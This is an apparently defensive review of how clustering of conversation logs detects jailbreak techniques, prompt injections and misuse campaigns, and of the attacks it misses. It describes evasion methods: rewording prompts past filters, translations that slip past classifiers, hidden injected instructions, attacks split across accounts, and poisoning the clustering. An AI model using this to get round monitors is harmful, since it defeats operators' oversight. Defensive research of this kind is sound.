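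Anthropic drops the size limits and the final privacy check in safety runs because those runs are meant to find accounts that break its rules so that it can act against them. The size limits would hide some of the accounts it most wants to find, since a lone attacker with one account never reaches the minimum number of accounts, however many prompts they send. The privacy check could also remove a cluster of harassment against a named person, because its description would identify the victim.

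Staff can trace the results of safety runs back to individual accounts, so Anthropic limits access to a few authorised people. These people read the conversations in a suspicious cluster before the company removes anyone. Anthropic takes no automatic action based only on a cluster, because it may include an innocent user.

### What Anthropic found with Clio

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Anthropic removed accounts. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together.

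Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, which draws on interviews with the Clio team, adds that the accounts seemed to word their prompts carefully to get past Anthropic's filters. The company already had keyword lists and classifiers for spam. On Clio's map, the network appeared as a separate cluster away from the popular subjects. Distances on such maps can be misleading, so this separation was only a reason to look more closely.

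In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed the accounts because they were coordinated, though it does not usually remove an account for a single violation of this kind. This case comes closest to the discovery of an attack technique, since the prompts shared a structure and not just a subject. But the researchers don't say whether the structure was new, or whether Claude would have refused the same request without it.

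In the remaining case, a large amount of traffic from several accounts looked suspicious, and investigators found that the account holders were selling access to Claude without permission.

Tamkin and colleagues report that several of these networks used prompt formats that simple text matching would have missed. Clio still grouped them because it compares meaning. The researchers don't give cluster sizes or dates for the three cases, or say how many clusters staff opened and dismissed. An outsider can't work out how early Clio found the networks or how much reading each one took.

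After the computer-use launch, Clio helped staff refine safety measures and act against some accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues do not describe a new kind of attack. Most of the activity Anthropic removed around the US election was general campaign work that its rules already prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

Comparing concern scores with classifier flags showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, even though Anthropic's rules forbid those too. Someone could use translation requests to evade the classifiers, but the researchers do not say whether users were doing this deliberately.

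### Jailbreaks in public collections

*Do Anything Now* (Shen et al., 2023) used community detection to group jailbreaks that people had shared online. It therefore sorted known attacks into families and did not have to pick them out of ordinary traffic. Later researchers used the collection as a reference list. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) analysed 666 of the collected prompts to compare them with user logs, and the 666 reported jailbreaks on JailbreakHunter's map are probably the same ones.

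The WildTeaming researchers themselves started from conversations in which nobody had been asked to attack a model. They worked in five steps:

1. They took single-turn conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged the prompt or the response.
2. They sent the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that produced a harmful response according to Llama Guard.
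3. They read about 200 of these and wrote a list of 35 tactics, each with a definition.
4. GPT-4 separated the plain request from each prompt and identified the tactics around it, both those on the list and new ones. For each new tactic, it wrote a definition.
5. They computed embeddings of the definitions and merged similar ones, using a similarity threshold of 0.75.

They compared definitions instead of names because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same tactic very different names. The method resembles Clio's, except that it describes how the user asks rather than what the user wants. It also works well for prompts that combine tactics, since a prompt with six tactics contributes six definitions.

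| Source | Prompts | Tactics found | Tactics per prompt | Clusters after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 43,220 | 5.49 | 2,526 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 62,218 | 6.93 | 3,903 |
| Both logs | 16,854 | 105,438 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
| *Do Anything Now* | 666 | 4,378 | 6.57 | 510 |
| HH-RLHF, a public set of safety-training data | 500 | 884 | 1.77 | 66 |

The researchers describe the 5,688 clusters as novel tactics, but GPT-4 also searched for the 35 tactics on the original list, so the total appears to include those. The rest are novel in the sense that earlier studies had not systematically documented them. They include putting a content warning before harmful text and hiding harm in humour, both of which users may have been doing for a long time.

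The number of clusters also depends heavily on the threshold and on GPT-4's wording. PIAtlas covers thousands of injection templates with 34 techniques, so many of the 5,688 clusters are probably small variations on each other. The two logs have 6,429 clusters when counted separately and 5,688 when combined. If merging worked the same way each time, only about 741 clusters, or 13%, occur in both. Perhaps users of the two services behaved differently, but GPT-4 may also have defined the same tactic in ways too different for the definitions to be merged. GPT-4 found nearly two tactics per prompt even in HH-RLHF, which the researchers consider not adversarial enough for safety training, so it may label some fairly plain requests as using tactics.

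The researchers conclude that the logs contain a richer set of tactics than the shared jailbreaks, but their cluster counts don't establish this. The logs have 11 times as many clusters, but also 25 times as many prompts. The shared jailbreaks produced more clusters per prompt (0.77 compared with 0.34), but this measure favors the smaller sample because new clusters become rarer as a sample grows. Drawing 666 prompts at random from the logs, to match the number of shared jailbreaks, and counting their clusters would allow a fair comparison.

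To test the tactics, the researchers had a language model combine samples of them into attacks on 159 harmful requests. Against GPT-4, this method, WildTeaming, found a working attack for 79.9% of the requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR, an existing automated method. The gap was wider when they measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five distinct attacks within 30 attempts. Averaged across those five rates, WildTeaming scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%. The mined tactics therefore made the attacks more varied, although the experiment doesn't show which of the 5,688 clusters would work alone.

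The researchers then built a training set of 262,000 prompts and responses. It includes harmless requests written in the style of attacks, so that a model learns to refuse requests because they are harmful, not because of their style. The ordinary crossword questions attached to the library's signature serve the same purpose.

WildTeaming has limitations as a model for live monitoring. It merged the tactics from the whole collection at once, so the clusters don't show how soon a new tactic would have stood out. There are also so many clusters that reading them all, at one minute each, would take a person about 95 hours.

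### How Anthropic detected its 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical of misuse. The report describes how each of the nine influence operations was discovered.

| How Anthropic found the operation | Number | Operations |
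|---|---|---|
| Outside tip | 2 | Russian-aligned radio content in the Central African Republic; political tweets in Kenya |
| Internal detections | 2 | A network of fake accounts aimed at Malaysia; articles for Russian state media |
| Investigations | 5 | About 70 fake news sites; Iranian state propaganda; invented news in Bangladesh; impersonation of an Iranian activist; a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood |

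Anthropic also says that internal investigations found four of its six weapons cases, and it doesn't say how it found the other two. One of the biological cases began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about a dangerous virus. The applicant's link to a military institute then prompted a wider investigation.

None of these reports credits a clustering algorithm. "Internal detections" could include one, but it could equally mean a classifier or a list of suspicious addresses. Anthropic is just as general about how it found 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, citing "a combination of automated safeguards and investigations".

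In these cases, Anthropic uses "cluster" to mean linked accounts, websites or activity. For example, investigators connected the 70 fake news sites to one Claude account because the sites shared hosting. This kind of evidence shows who controls a group of accounts or sites. It can expose a campaign even if every prompt is different, but it doesn't show how the prompts get past a model's rules.

Several of the operations were so repetitive that prompt clustering would have had a good chance of finding them. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts and used a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The Kenyan operator asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets and used the same template to advertise shops. Clustering by topic would have separated the political prompts from the advertising, but clustering by prompt structure would probably have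 grouped them together. Honest businesses also use templates, so staff would still have needed evidence of deception.

### Which of the findings were new

| Finding | In what sense it was new | What the researchers or staff grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Search-engine spam | A campaign | Conversations, then accounts |
| Shared structure for explicit role-play | A campaign, possibly with a new technique | Conversations, then accounts |
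| Resold access | A campaign | Traffic from several accounts |
| Election material | A known kind of misuse, applied to a new event | Conversations |
| Translations of explicit text | A known payload in a form that classifiers missed | Conversations |
| *Do Anything Now* communities | Not new, since people were already sharing the prompts | Prompts |
| WildTeaming tactics | Techniques missing from earlier lists | Definitions of tactics |
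| Nine influence operations of 2026 | Campaigns | Accounts and websites, with no credit to clustering |

Clio's clearest successes are in finding campaigns, which produce many similar records in a short time and can be confirmed with account data. A new technique may start with only a few prompts from one person, and staff have to show that it differs from the techniques they already know. In JailbreakHunter's case study, a supposedly separate class of jailbreak had already appeared in an earlier paper.

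WildTeaming provides the best evidence for new techniques, but GPT-4 did most of the discovery by listing the tactics in every prompt. Clustering then removed the duplicates. An operator could do the same with its flagged records, paying to run a model on each one and then using clustering to reduce a hundred thousand descriptions to a few thousand.

### Hiding a technique to see whether clustering finds it

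A direct test would hide an attack technique in realistic traffic, run the system without any knowledge of it, and measure whether staff find it, how long that takes and how much they have to read first. Several of the studies described so far do part of this, but none does all of it. Hawkins and colleagues hid each of five attack strategies in turn, but they hid them from a classifier. Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a person had to read before reaching a confirmed problem, but they studied coding agents. Mathes and colleagues added simulated outbreaks to real hospital records and measured how many each alarm caught. LeakSealer's random split let the same kinds of attack appear in both training and testing.

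A full test could run as follows:

1. Researchers choose a technique with prompts from many different authors. They remove it from the library of known attacks, from the classifier's training data and from any examples they give to a language model. Ideally, the technique became public after the training of every model in the system, since a model may otherwise recognise it from memory.
2. They add its prompts to dated traffic, a few in the first week and more each week after that. The payloads vary, and some attempts fail. The prompts pass through the usual flagging step, which may miss some of them.
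3. The system runs week by week, with settings that the researchers fixed in advance and without access to later records.
4. Reviewers read the clusters in the order that the system ranks them, for a set number of hours. They don't know which technique is hidden. In some runs nothing is hidden, which shows how often they report a discovery that isn't there.
5. The researchers count the technique as found when a reviewer describes it correctly from a cluster. They record how many times attackers had used it by then, and how many prompts the reviewers had read, including those in useless clusters.
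6. They turn the reviewer's description into a signature and test it on later uses and on harmless prompts.

The same reviewers should also spend the same number of hours on simpler methods, such as reading flagged prompts at random. Random reading can work surprisingly well. Suppose attackers use a technique 2, 4, 8 and 16 times in its first four weeks, every use is flagged, and reviewers read 200 flagged prompts a week.

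| By the end of | Total uses | Chance of having read at least one, with 2,000 flagged prompts a week | The same, with 200,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2 | 19% | 0.2% |
| Week 2 | 6 | 47% | 0.6% |
| Week 3 | 14 | 77% | 1.4% |
| Week 4 | 30 | 96% | 3.0% |

With a minimum cluster size of ten, weekly clustering can't find the technique before week 4. Clustering all the weeks together could find it in week 3. On the smaller service, a reviewer who reads at random has probably seen an example by then, although one strange prompt is easier to dismiss than ten. On the larger service, random reading will almost certainly miss the technique, so clustering is much more useful there. Results from a test that doesn't report traffic volume would be hard to apply to another service.

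The researchers would also need to repeat the test with many techniques. If they tried 20 and clustering found 12, the true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. They should include both techniques that spread by copying and techniques that people worded independently, because the PIAtlas results suggest that clustering will do much better on copies.

Some of the data for such a test already exists. *JailbreaksOverTime* contains harmless prompts with dates and 76 jailbreak templates with about 40 uses each, so researchers could hide one template at a time. That would test only copied attacks, on a partly simulated timeline. With WildTeaming's data, they could remove one of the 35 tactics from the list, then check whether GPT-4 describes it as new and whether the descriptions merge into one cluster.

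Anthropic could run a version for campaigns on its own records. For each confirmed operation, it could cluster the logs as they stood in the weeks before detection and check whether the operator's prompts already formed a group that a reviewer would have opened. This would show how much time clustering might have saved, but only for operations that somebody eventually found.

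## Attacks that clustering misses

### Attacks too rare to form a cluster

A technique can be common enough to worry an operator and still leave too few records to cluster. Suppose the library's assistant now handles a million conversations a week, and 300 of them use the crossword trick. The classifier flags 10% of these, or 30. To save money, the library clusters only a 20% sample of its flagged records, so on average 6 reach the algorithm. With a minimum cluster size of 10, those 6 become noise points. The number reaching the algorithm varies by chance, but if each use is flagged and sampled independently, it will be 10 or more in only about 8% of weeks.

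The result depends heavily on the flag rate. Tamkin and colleagues measured rates of 31% and 60% in two clusters of fictional content, and at those rates the sample would contain about 19 or 36 of the 300 uses. A new technique could easily be flagged less often than either cluster, because nobody has trained a classifier on it.

The library can flag more, sample more or combine several weeks. Each option may also add harmless records, and more of those will lie close together by chance. Suppose the service flags 1% of conversations, which gives 10,000 records, and the 20% sample contains 2,000 of them. Suppose also that unrelated records are evenly scattered and that each has, on average, one other record close enough to count as a neighbour. A record needs nine neighbours to make a group of ten, which almost never happens by chance in this sample. If the library clusters all 10,000 flagged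 records, the average rises to five neighbours, and about 680 records will have nine or more. Many of those will belong to the same groups, but staff would still face many false clusters.

The library can avoid chance clusters by raising the minimum cluster size. The table shows the lowest minimum at which, on average, fewer than one record has enough neighbours by chance. It also shows how likely it is that there are enough crossword attacks to reach that minimum, assuming they all lie close together.

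| Change | Crossword records, on average | Records to cluster | Minimum cluster size | Chance that the attack reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2,000 | 8 | 25% |
| Cluster every flagged record | 30 | 10,000 | 17 | Over 99% |
| Keep the 20% sample but combine four weeks | 24 | 8,000 | 15 | 98% |
| Loosen the classifier, so that it flags 30% of the attacks and 5% of all traffic | 18 | 10,000 | 17 | 63% |
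| Improve the classifier, so that it flags 30% of the attacks and still 1% of all traffic | 18 | 2,000 | 8 | Over 99% |

Clustering every flagged record is the best value, since the extra 8,000 records would cost about $4 at the price Tamkin and colleagues reported. Combining four weeks of records works nearly as well, but attackers will have used the technique 1,200 times by then. Loosening the classifier triples the number of attacks in the sample but quintuples the number of other records. Real prompts concentrate on popular subjects, so an operator would have to measure how often groups form by chance in its own data. If no detector flags the technique at all, only improving the detector helps.

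Some attacks are much rarer than 300 in a million. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 prompt injections, or about one in 100,000. If an assistant read a million pages like those, it would encounter about ten injections of all kinds, and the library's flagging and sampling would keep an average of 0.2 of them.

An operator that clusters only successful attacks has even less data. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of distinct submissions to two public competitions achieved their objective. At that rate, 300 attempts would produce about six successes. Attacks on an ordinary service may succeed more often, because the competitors faced defences built to stop them, but the failed attempts are still worth keeping.

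An attack that appears in only one record can't form a cluster, whatever the settings. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare but possibly very serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also say that it can't prove that a pattern is absent, because errors in the process or a careful adversary could hide one. Reading a random sample gives firmer but limited evidence of absence. If a technique occurs 300 times in a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has a 5% chance of containing no example.

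Malware researchers have the same difficulty with programs that resemble no others. *Malware Clustering in the Wild* (S, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes work by Bak and colleagues in which a density-based algorithm left up to 68% of a collection ungrouped. The survey explains that the collection may have contained many such programs. Some could belong to new malware families, yet the survey lists outliers among the least studied topics in the field. For prompts, the best response is to re-examine noise points over longer periods and have a person read some of them individually.

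### Attacks divided among turns, accounts and providers

Clustering works well when many accounts send similar prompts, as the spam network found by Clio did, but badly when an attacker splits a task across different kinds of prompts. For example, a reader who wants the ending of a mystery novel could ask the library's assistant, in three separate conversations, who had a key to the study, who was out of the house at nine and which guest is left-handed. None of the answers gives away the ending, but together they leave only one suspect. A clustering algorithm will group each question with honest questions about the plot.

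When the parts of an attack are turns of one conversation, clustering whole conversations keeps them together. Damianakis and Psounis instead label each turn of such attacks separately. This suits a catalogue of how people word injections, but it doesn't capture how each turn prepares for the next.

When the parts of an attack come from different accounts, the operator has to link the accounts before it can see the attack. Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor does this, though it missed about a third of the attacks in their simulation. An operator could also link accounts that share payment details or that open within minutes of each other, with some loss of privacy.

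Attacks split across providers are even harder to detect, because no single company has all the records. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a fundamental limitation of Clio, one that a better model or clustering algorithm would not remove. A single company may not cluster all of its own traffic either. Anthropic runs Clio for safety on its consumer traffic and part of the traffic from its own API, and it excludes some customers, including trusted organisations whose agreements forbid it to retain their data.

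Providers could exchange attack signatures, but someone first has to recognise the attack, and if it is split across several services, each company's part may look like ordinary use. Tamkin and colleagues also point out that Clio analyses conversations and can't observe what people do with the answers. The first clear evidence of a split attack may therefore come from a victim or an outside investigator who traces the damage back to those services.

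### When the trick is in the delivery

A publisher could add a hidden line to the library's catalogue, telling the assistant to recommend the publisher's books. A reader could type the same sentence as an honest request. If the library embeds only the words, both records get the same embedding, and the attack ends up in a cluster of harmless requests.

Damianakis and Psounis call the way an attack's text reaches the model its *delivery*. This includes the channel, such as an email or a web page, the medium, such as text or an image, and formatting that hides words from people but not from the model. They deliberately leave delivery out of PIAtlas, and their collection of 444,498 attack instructions contains only text. Their clustering results therefore don't show whether an algorithm would notice a new delivery.

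An operator can lose this information at three points:

- **Collection.** A log of user prompts won't contain instructions from a document, a tool or another agent. Damianakis and Psounis cite EchoLeak, an attack that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without requiring the victim to click anything.
- **Cleaning.** Programs often remove formatting and unusual characters before they compute an embedding. This helps them match disguised copies of known attacks, but it can delete the part that made a new one work.
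- **Representation.** A text embedding has no place for a sound or an altered image that contains no readable instruction.

Reviewers can also miss new attacks. Damianakis and Psounis regard several recent threats, including instructions that attackers plant in an agent's long-term memory, as familiar kinds of text arriving through new channels. A reviewer who sees only the text may correctly recognise an old technique and close the case without noticing that it came through an unguarded channel.

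The best countermeasure is to store each original record alongside its cleaned copy, with the channel and file type. Staff can then count each cluster's records by channel. If a sentence that normally comes from users starts appearing in tool outputs, the change is worth investigating even if the cluster isn't growing. Staff can also compare what a person would see on a page with what the model received, and flag large differences. This second check doesn't require clustering, but neither check will find an attack through a channel that the operator doesn't record.

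### Attacks that never repeat their wording

A program can keep rewording an attack so that too few similar records are flagged to form a cluster. If it sends an attack 300 times in 50 very different wordings, each wording appears an average of six times. At a flag rate of 10%, that leaves an average of 0.6 records per wording, even when every flagged record is clustered. Clustering over a longer period doesn't help if the program keeps inventing new wordings, because each week's examples are as different from last week's as they are from each other.

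How much automated rewriting hinders clustering depends on whether the embedding captures anything that the rewriting preserves. PIAtlas templates from different benchmarks hardly ever shared a cluster, even when they used the same technique. Variants that a program generates from one prompt may have more in common than templates written independently, but the PIAtlas experiment didn't test this.

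Automated attacks don't have to be readable, as GCG's strings show. Ball and colleagues' plots of activations suggest that an operator with access to its model's internals may have a better chance of grouping such attacks than one with only the text.

Operators can also look at what the attacks do, as in active monitoring, but this fails when a program writes a separate prompt for each payload. The remaining evidence may be in the accounts, since the program needs at least one to send hundreds of rewritten attempts.

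### Clustering under attack

So far the attackers have only been trying to get past the model, but they could also try to disrupt the clustering itself. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two aims. In *poisoning*, the attacker adds records that make the clustering of all the other records worse. In *obfuscation*, the attacker disguises particular records so that they join a harmless cluster, and leaves the other clusters largely unchanged.

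The researchers tested both on single-linkage clustering, which joins groups through their closest members, much as the similarity-threshold method does. In one test, 475 malware samples initially formed about nine clusters. The most effective attacks split these into 20 to 25 when planted samples made up 5% of the data. In another test, on about 1,000 images of handwritten digits, planting about two images (0.2% of the data) was enough to raise the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the most the test allowed. Samples planted at random had almost no effect in these two tests, because the algorithm put each one in its own cluster.

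Stability tests don't solve this problem. Biggio and colleagues note that research on stability generally assumes random disturbances, while an attacker chooses the most damaging ones. Even if a cluster survives a hundred bootstrap runs, an attacker may have built it or merged it with another.

The experiments assume an attacker who knows the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. Someone attacking a language-model service rarely knows any of these and can't see other users' prompts. They also have to write text that produces the right embedding and still works as an attack, which is harder than choosing feature values directly. Single-linkage clustering is also easy to attack. HDBSCAN's core distances give some protection against stray records that connect two groups, though the algorithm was not designed to resist deliberate attacks.

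Later work is less reassuring on some of these points. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes an attack that requires no inside knowledge of the system and reports success against every algorithm tested. It also proves that attacks on k-means can move records the attacker never altered into different clusters. The method is designed for clusters that a straight boundary can separate, and clusters of prompts may not be separable in this way. S and colleagues still list resistance to deliberate evasion as an open question for malware clustering, and none of the prompt-clustering studies described so far measured it.

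The available defences make manipulation harder but don't rule it out. Poisoning 5% of a 2,000-record sample takes 100 records. If the library keeps at most three similar records per account and the planted records resemble each other, the attacker needs at least 34 accounts. The library can also cluster records from long-established accounts separately and compare the results with those for all accounts. A large difference could mean that someone is interfering, or just that newcomers ask about different things. Planting records also carries some risk for the attacker, because it gives staff more evidence about which accounts belong together.

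### What intrusion detection and malware research learned

Security researchers tried to find unknown attacks by looking for unusual behaviour long before language models existed. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine-learning systems for detecting abnormal network traffic did well in research but were seldom used in practice. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than at finding something new. They also pointed to the serious consequences of mistakes, the shortage of good data, and the enormous variation in ordinary traffic. Even when an alarm was correct, staff knew only that something was unusual, not whether it was an attack, a problem they called the *semantic gap*.

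Most of this applies to prompts. Clio's Dungeons & Dragons cluster illustrates the semantic gap, and school terms, product launches and jokes make prompt traffic vary just as much. But clustering is an easier task than the one attempted by the systems they criticised, because it looks for groups of similar records rather than single abnormal ones. Prompts are also easier to interpret than network traffic. A reviewer can often read one in seconds and see what the user wanted, so a false alarm does less harm, provided that nobody blocks users automatically.

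Malware research is a closer comparison, since it uses clustering for nearly the same purpose and has had some successes. S and colleagues describe a system by Liu and colleagues that used density-based clustering on programs without a clear family. According to an expert review, it identified 86.7% of the new malware. Bhandary and colleagues used HDBSCAN on more than 600,000 ransomware samples and generated signatures for whole families with high precision.

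Test results for malware clustering can also be misleading. Bayer and colleagues reported a precision of 0.984 and a recall of 0.930 for their method. They had started with 14,212 malware samples but tested it on only 2,658, the ones that most of six antivirus programs labelled the same way. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering*, suspected that these samples were the easy ones. They ran three plagiarism detectors on the same samples. The detectors were designed to find copied software, not to deal with disguised malware, but they did about as well as Bayer and colleagues' method. The best had an F1 of 0.960, compared with 0.956 for that method.

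Both the specialised method and the plagiarism detectors did badly on a new set of samples that four antivirus programs labelled consistently, so Li and colleagues call the evidence for their suspicion inconclusive. They found another likely reason why the results differed between the two sets, which is that two large families dominated the first set, while the second was spread more evenly over many families. High scores are easier to get by chance when a few families dominate.

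The effect is easy to reproduce with invented prompts. An algorithm that puts 1,000 attacks into one cluster, for example, is useless. Precision here is the share of records that belong to the most common family in their cluster, and recall is the share that fall in the cluster holding the most records from their family.

| The 1,000 attacks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 copies of the butler prompt, and 10 each of ten other techniques | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |
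| Eleven techniques of about equal size | 0.09 | 1 | 0.17 |

A test collection full of copied jailbreaks could make a bad method look excellent. Something similar may have happened with PIAtlas, whose scores depended heavily on one large benchmark. Researchers also often select prompts on which classifiers agree, as WildTeaming did with two classifiers. That was sensible for collecting effective tactics, but a clustering test on the selected prompts would leave out the attacks on which classifiers disagree.

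Test collections can also be too small or leave out the difficult records. *Clustering Malware at Scale* (Mocko, Ševcech and Chudá, 2025) found that two studies of a benchmark with about 3,000 malware families had used only seven of them. It also cites work by Ali and colleagues that reached 98% purity after treating 34% of the samples as noise. An operator looking for new attacks should ask what those samples were, since a new attack could also be treated as noise.

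Mocko and colleagues clustered two full public benchmarks and a company's private collection. K-means and a related method called BIRCH produced purer clusters than hierarchical clustering or DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN. This agrees with the PIAtlas results. Cluster quality also varied between the collections, so success on one is weak evidence of success on another.

Adding harmless programs to the malware made the clusters only slightly worse. This seems unlikely to carry over fully to prompts, because a disguised prompt is written to resemble harmless ones, as the library's attacks resemble genuine crossword questions. If it did carry over, operators could cluster all their traffic and stop depending on flags.

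To group malware, an analyst can run each program in a controlled environment and record what it does, even if its code is disguised. The nearest equivalent for a prompt is sending it to a model, but the response varies between attempts and model versions. Malware families also usually share code because their authors copied it, whereas two people can invent the crossword trick independently and write prompts with no sentence in common.

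S and colleagues complain that many malware studies use private data and report their methods inconsistently, which makes results hard to compare. The published work on prompts has the same problem. The most impressive examples of clustering in real traffic come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't examine.

### Whether a shorter search is enough

Defenders of clustering can reply to many of these criticisms that it only has to help human analysts find some attacks sooner than they otherwise would, not find every attack or decide which groups are harmful. Tamkin and colleagues take this position, describing Clio's output as a starting point for further investigation and recommending other methods alongside it.

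The reply is reasonable, but grouping alone may not shorten the search by much. The library's 10,000 flagged records contain 30 crossword attacks, so a reviewer who reads the records in random order will reach the first attack after about 323 records on average. If clustering produces 100 groups, one of which contains the attacks, a reviewer who reads five prompts from each group, taking the groups in random order, will finish the right one after about 250 prompts on average. If a good ranking puts that group among the first ten, the reviewer will need to read at most 50 prompts.

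Ranking accounts for most of the time saved in this example. Grouping helps in a different way, because five similar prompts are more convincing evidence of an attack than one. A reviewer who reads prompts at random might see a single crossword attack and mistake it for a real puzzle.

Researchers could test the defenders' reply by hiding a known attack technique in realistic traffic. The reply would be supported if reviewers using clusters found the technique in fewer hours than reviewers using a simpler method. The strongest simpler method is probably a list of suspicious conversations that the usual detectors missed. Zhong and colleagues' result with coding agents is encouraging, but it compares their ranking with reading at random rather than with such a list.

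Operators could also gather evidence from daily work. For each attack they confirm, they could record which method found it first, when it was first used, and whether its records were in a cluster at the time. After a year, this log would show how often clustering found an attack first and how often the right cluster existed but nobody opened it. Unopened clusters are a problem with ranking or staffing, not with the algorithm.

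A shorter search can also lead staff to miss attacks. If they move all their reading time to clusters, they may stop reading noise points and random samples, where the attacks described above are more likely to be. The operator should therefore account for what the old method would have found in those hours before claiming that clustering saves time.

### Other ways to find the missing attacks

Operators have three main alternatives to clustering. In *red teaming*, people or programs attack the system on the operator's behalf. In a *bug bounty*, the operator pays outsiders who report attacks that work. *Policy-based monitoring* checks each conversation against the operator's written rules, usually with a classifier or a language model.

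| What clustering misses | Red teaming | Bug bounty | Policy-based monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single extreme case | Can find the weakness before anyone uses it | One good report is enough | Can flag it without similar records, if the harm is recognisable |
| An attack divided among accounts or providers | Can test it if the testers may use several services | Possible if the rules accept attacks that involve other companies | Weak, since each part may obey the rules |
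| A trick in the delivery | Strong if testers control the documents and tools that the model reads | Strong, since a report can include the original file | Works only if the monitor receives the same input as the model |
| An attack that changes its wording | Can generate many variations | One report may explain the method behind them all | Can recognise the harmful result, whatever the wording |
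| Deliberate disruption of the clusters | Can test for it | Difficult, since outsiders can't see the clusters | Unaffected if it judges each conversation separately |

Red teaming is best suited to most of these gaps because it doesn't depend on attackers leaving enough records, but testers mostly try attacks they can think of. Tamkin and colleagues give this weakness in pre-release testing as one reason for building Clio. Automated testing has a similar weakness. Damianakis and Psounis argue that a program that makes small changes to known attacks will stay close to them, while one that tries random text will spend almost all its effort on prompts that do nothing. Attackers in the competition they studied also favoured mechanisms that the usual benchmarks rarely test, so a team that relies on those benchmarks will mostly practise against other attacks.

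A bug bounty brings in people with different ideas for attacks, and a useful report explains how the attack works, which saves the reviewer much of the work of writing a signature. But a bounty doesn't attract people who would rather keep using an attack than be paid for reporting it. Like red teaming, it shows that an attack is possible but not whether anyone has used it in real traffic, so the operator still has to search its logs for earlier uses.

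Policy-based monitoring examines real traffic and can act on a single conversation. It works best when the harm is visible and the rules already describe it. Anthropic's classifiers often missed translations of explicit text, which shows that a written rule isn't enough. A monitor also can't detect that 40 acceptable conversations from 40 accounts are part of one campaign, which is what clustering does best.

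The overlap between two methods can give a rough estimate of how many attacks both miss. Suppose that over a year clustering finds 12 techniques and red teaming finds 20, with 4 in common. Clustering found 4 of the red team's 20, or a fifth. If it also found a fifth of all techniques in use, there were about 60 in total, and the two methods together found 28. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

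The estimate assumes that the two methods find attacks independently and draw from the same set of techniques, which is doubtful. If both tend to find the easy attacks, the true total is higher than 60. If clustering finds mostly copied attacks and red teaming finds mostly rare ones, the overlap is smaller than chance would produce, and the estimate is too high. The operator would also have to exclude any red-team attacks that nobody had used in real traffic, because clustering could not have found them.
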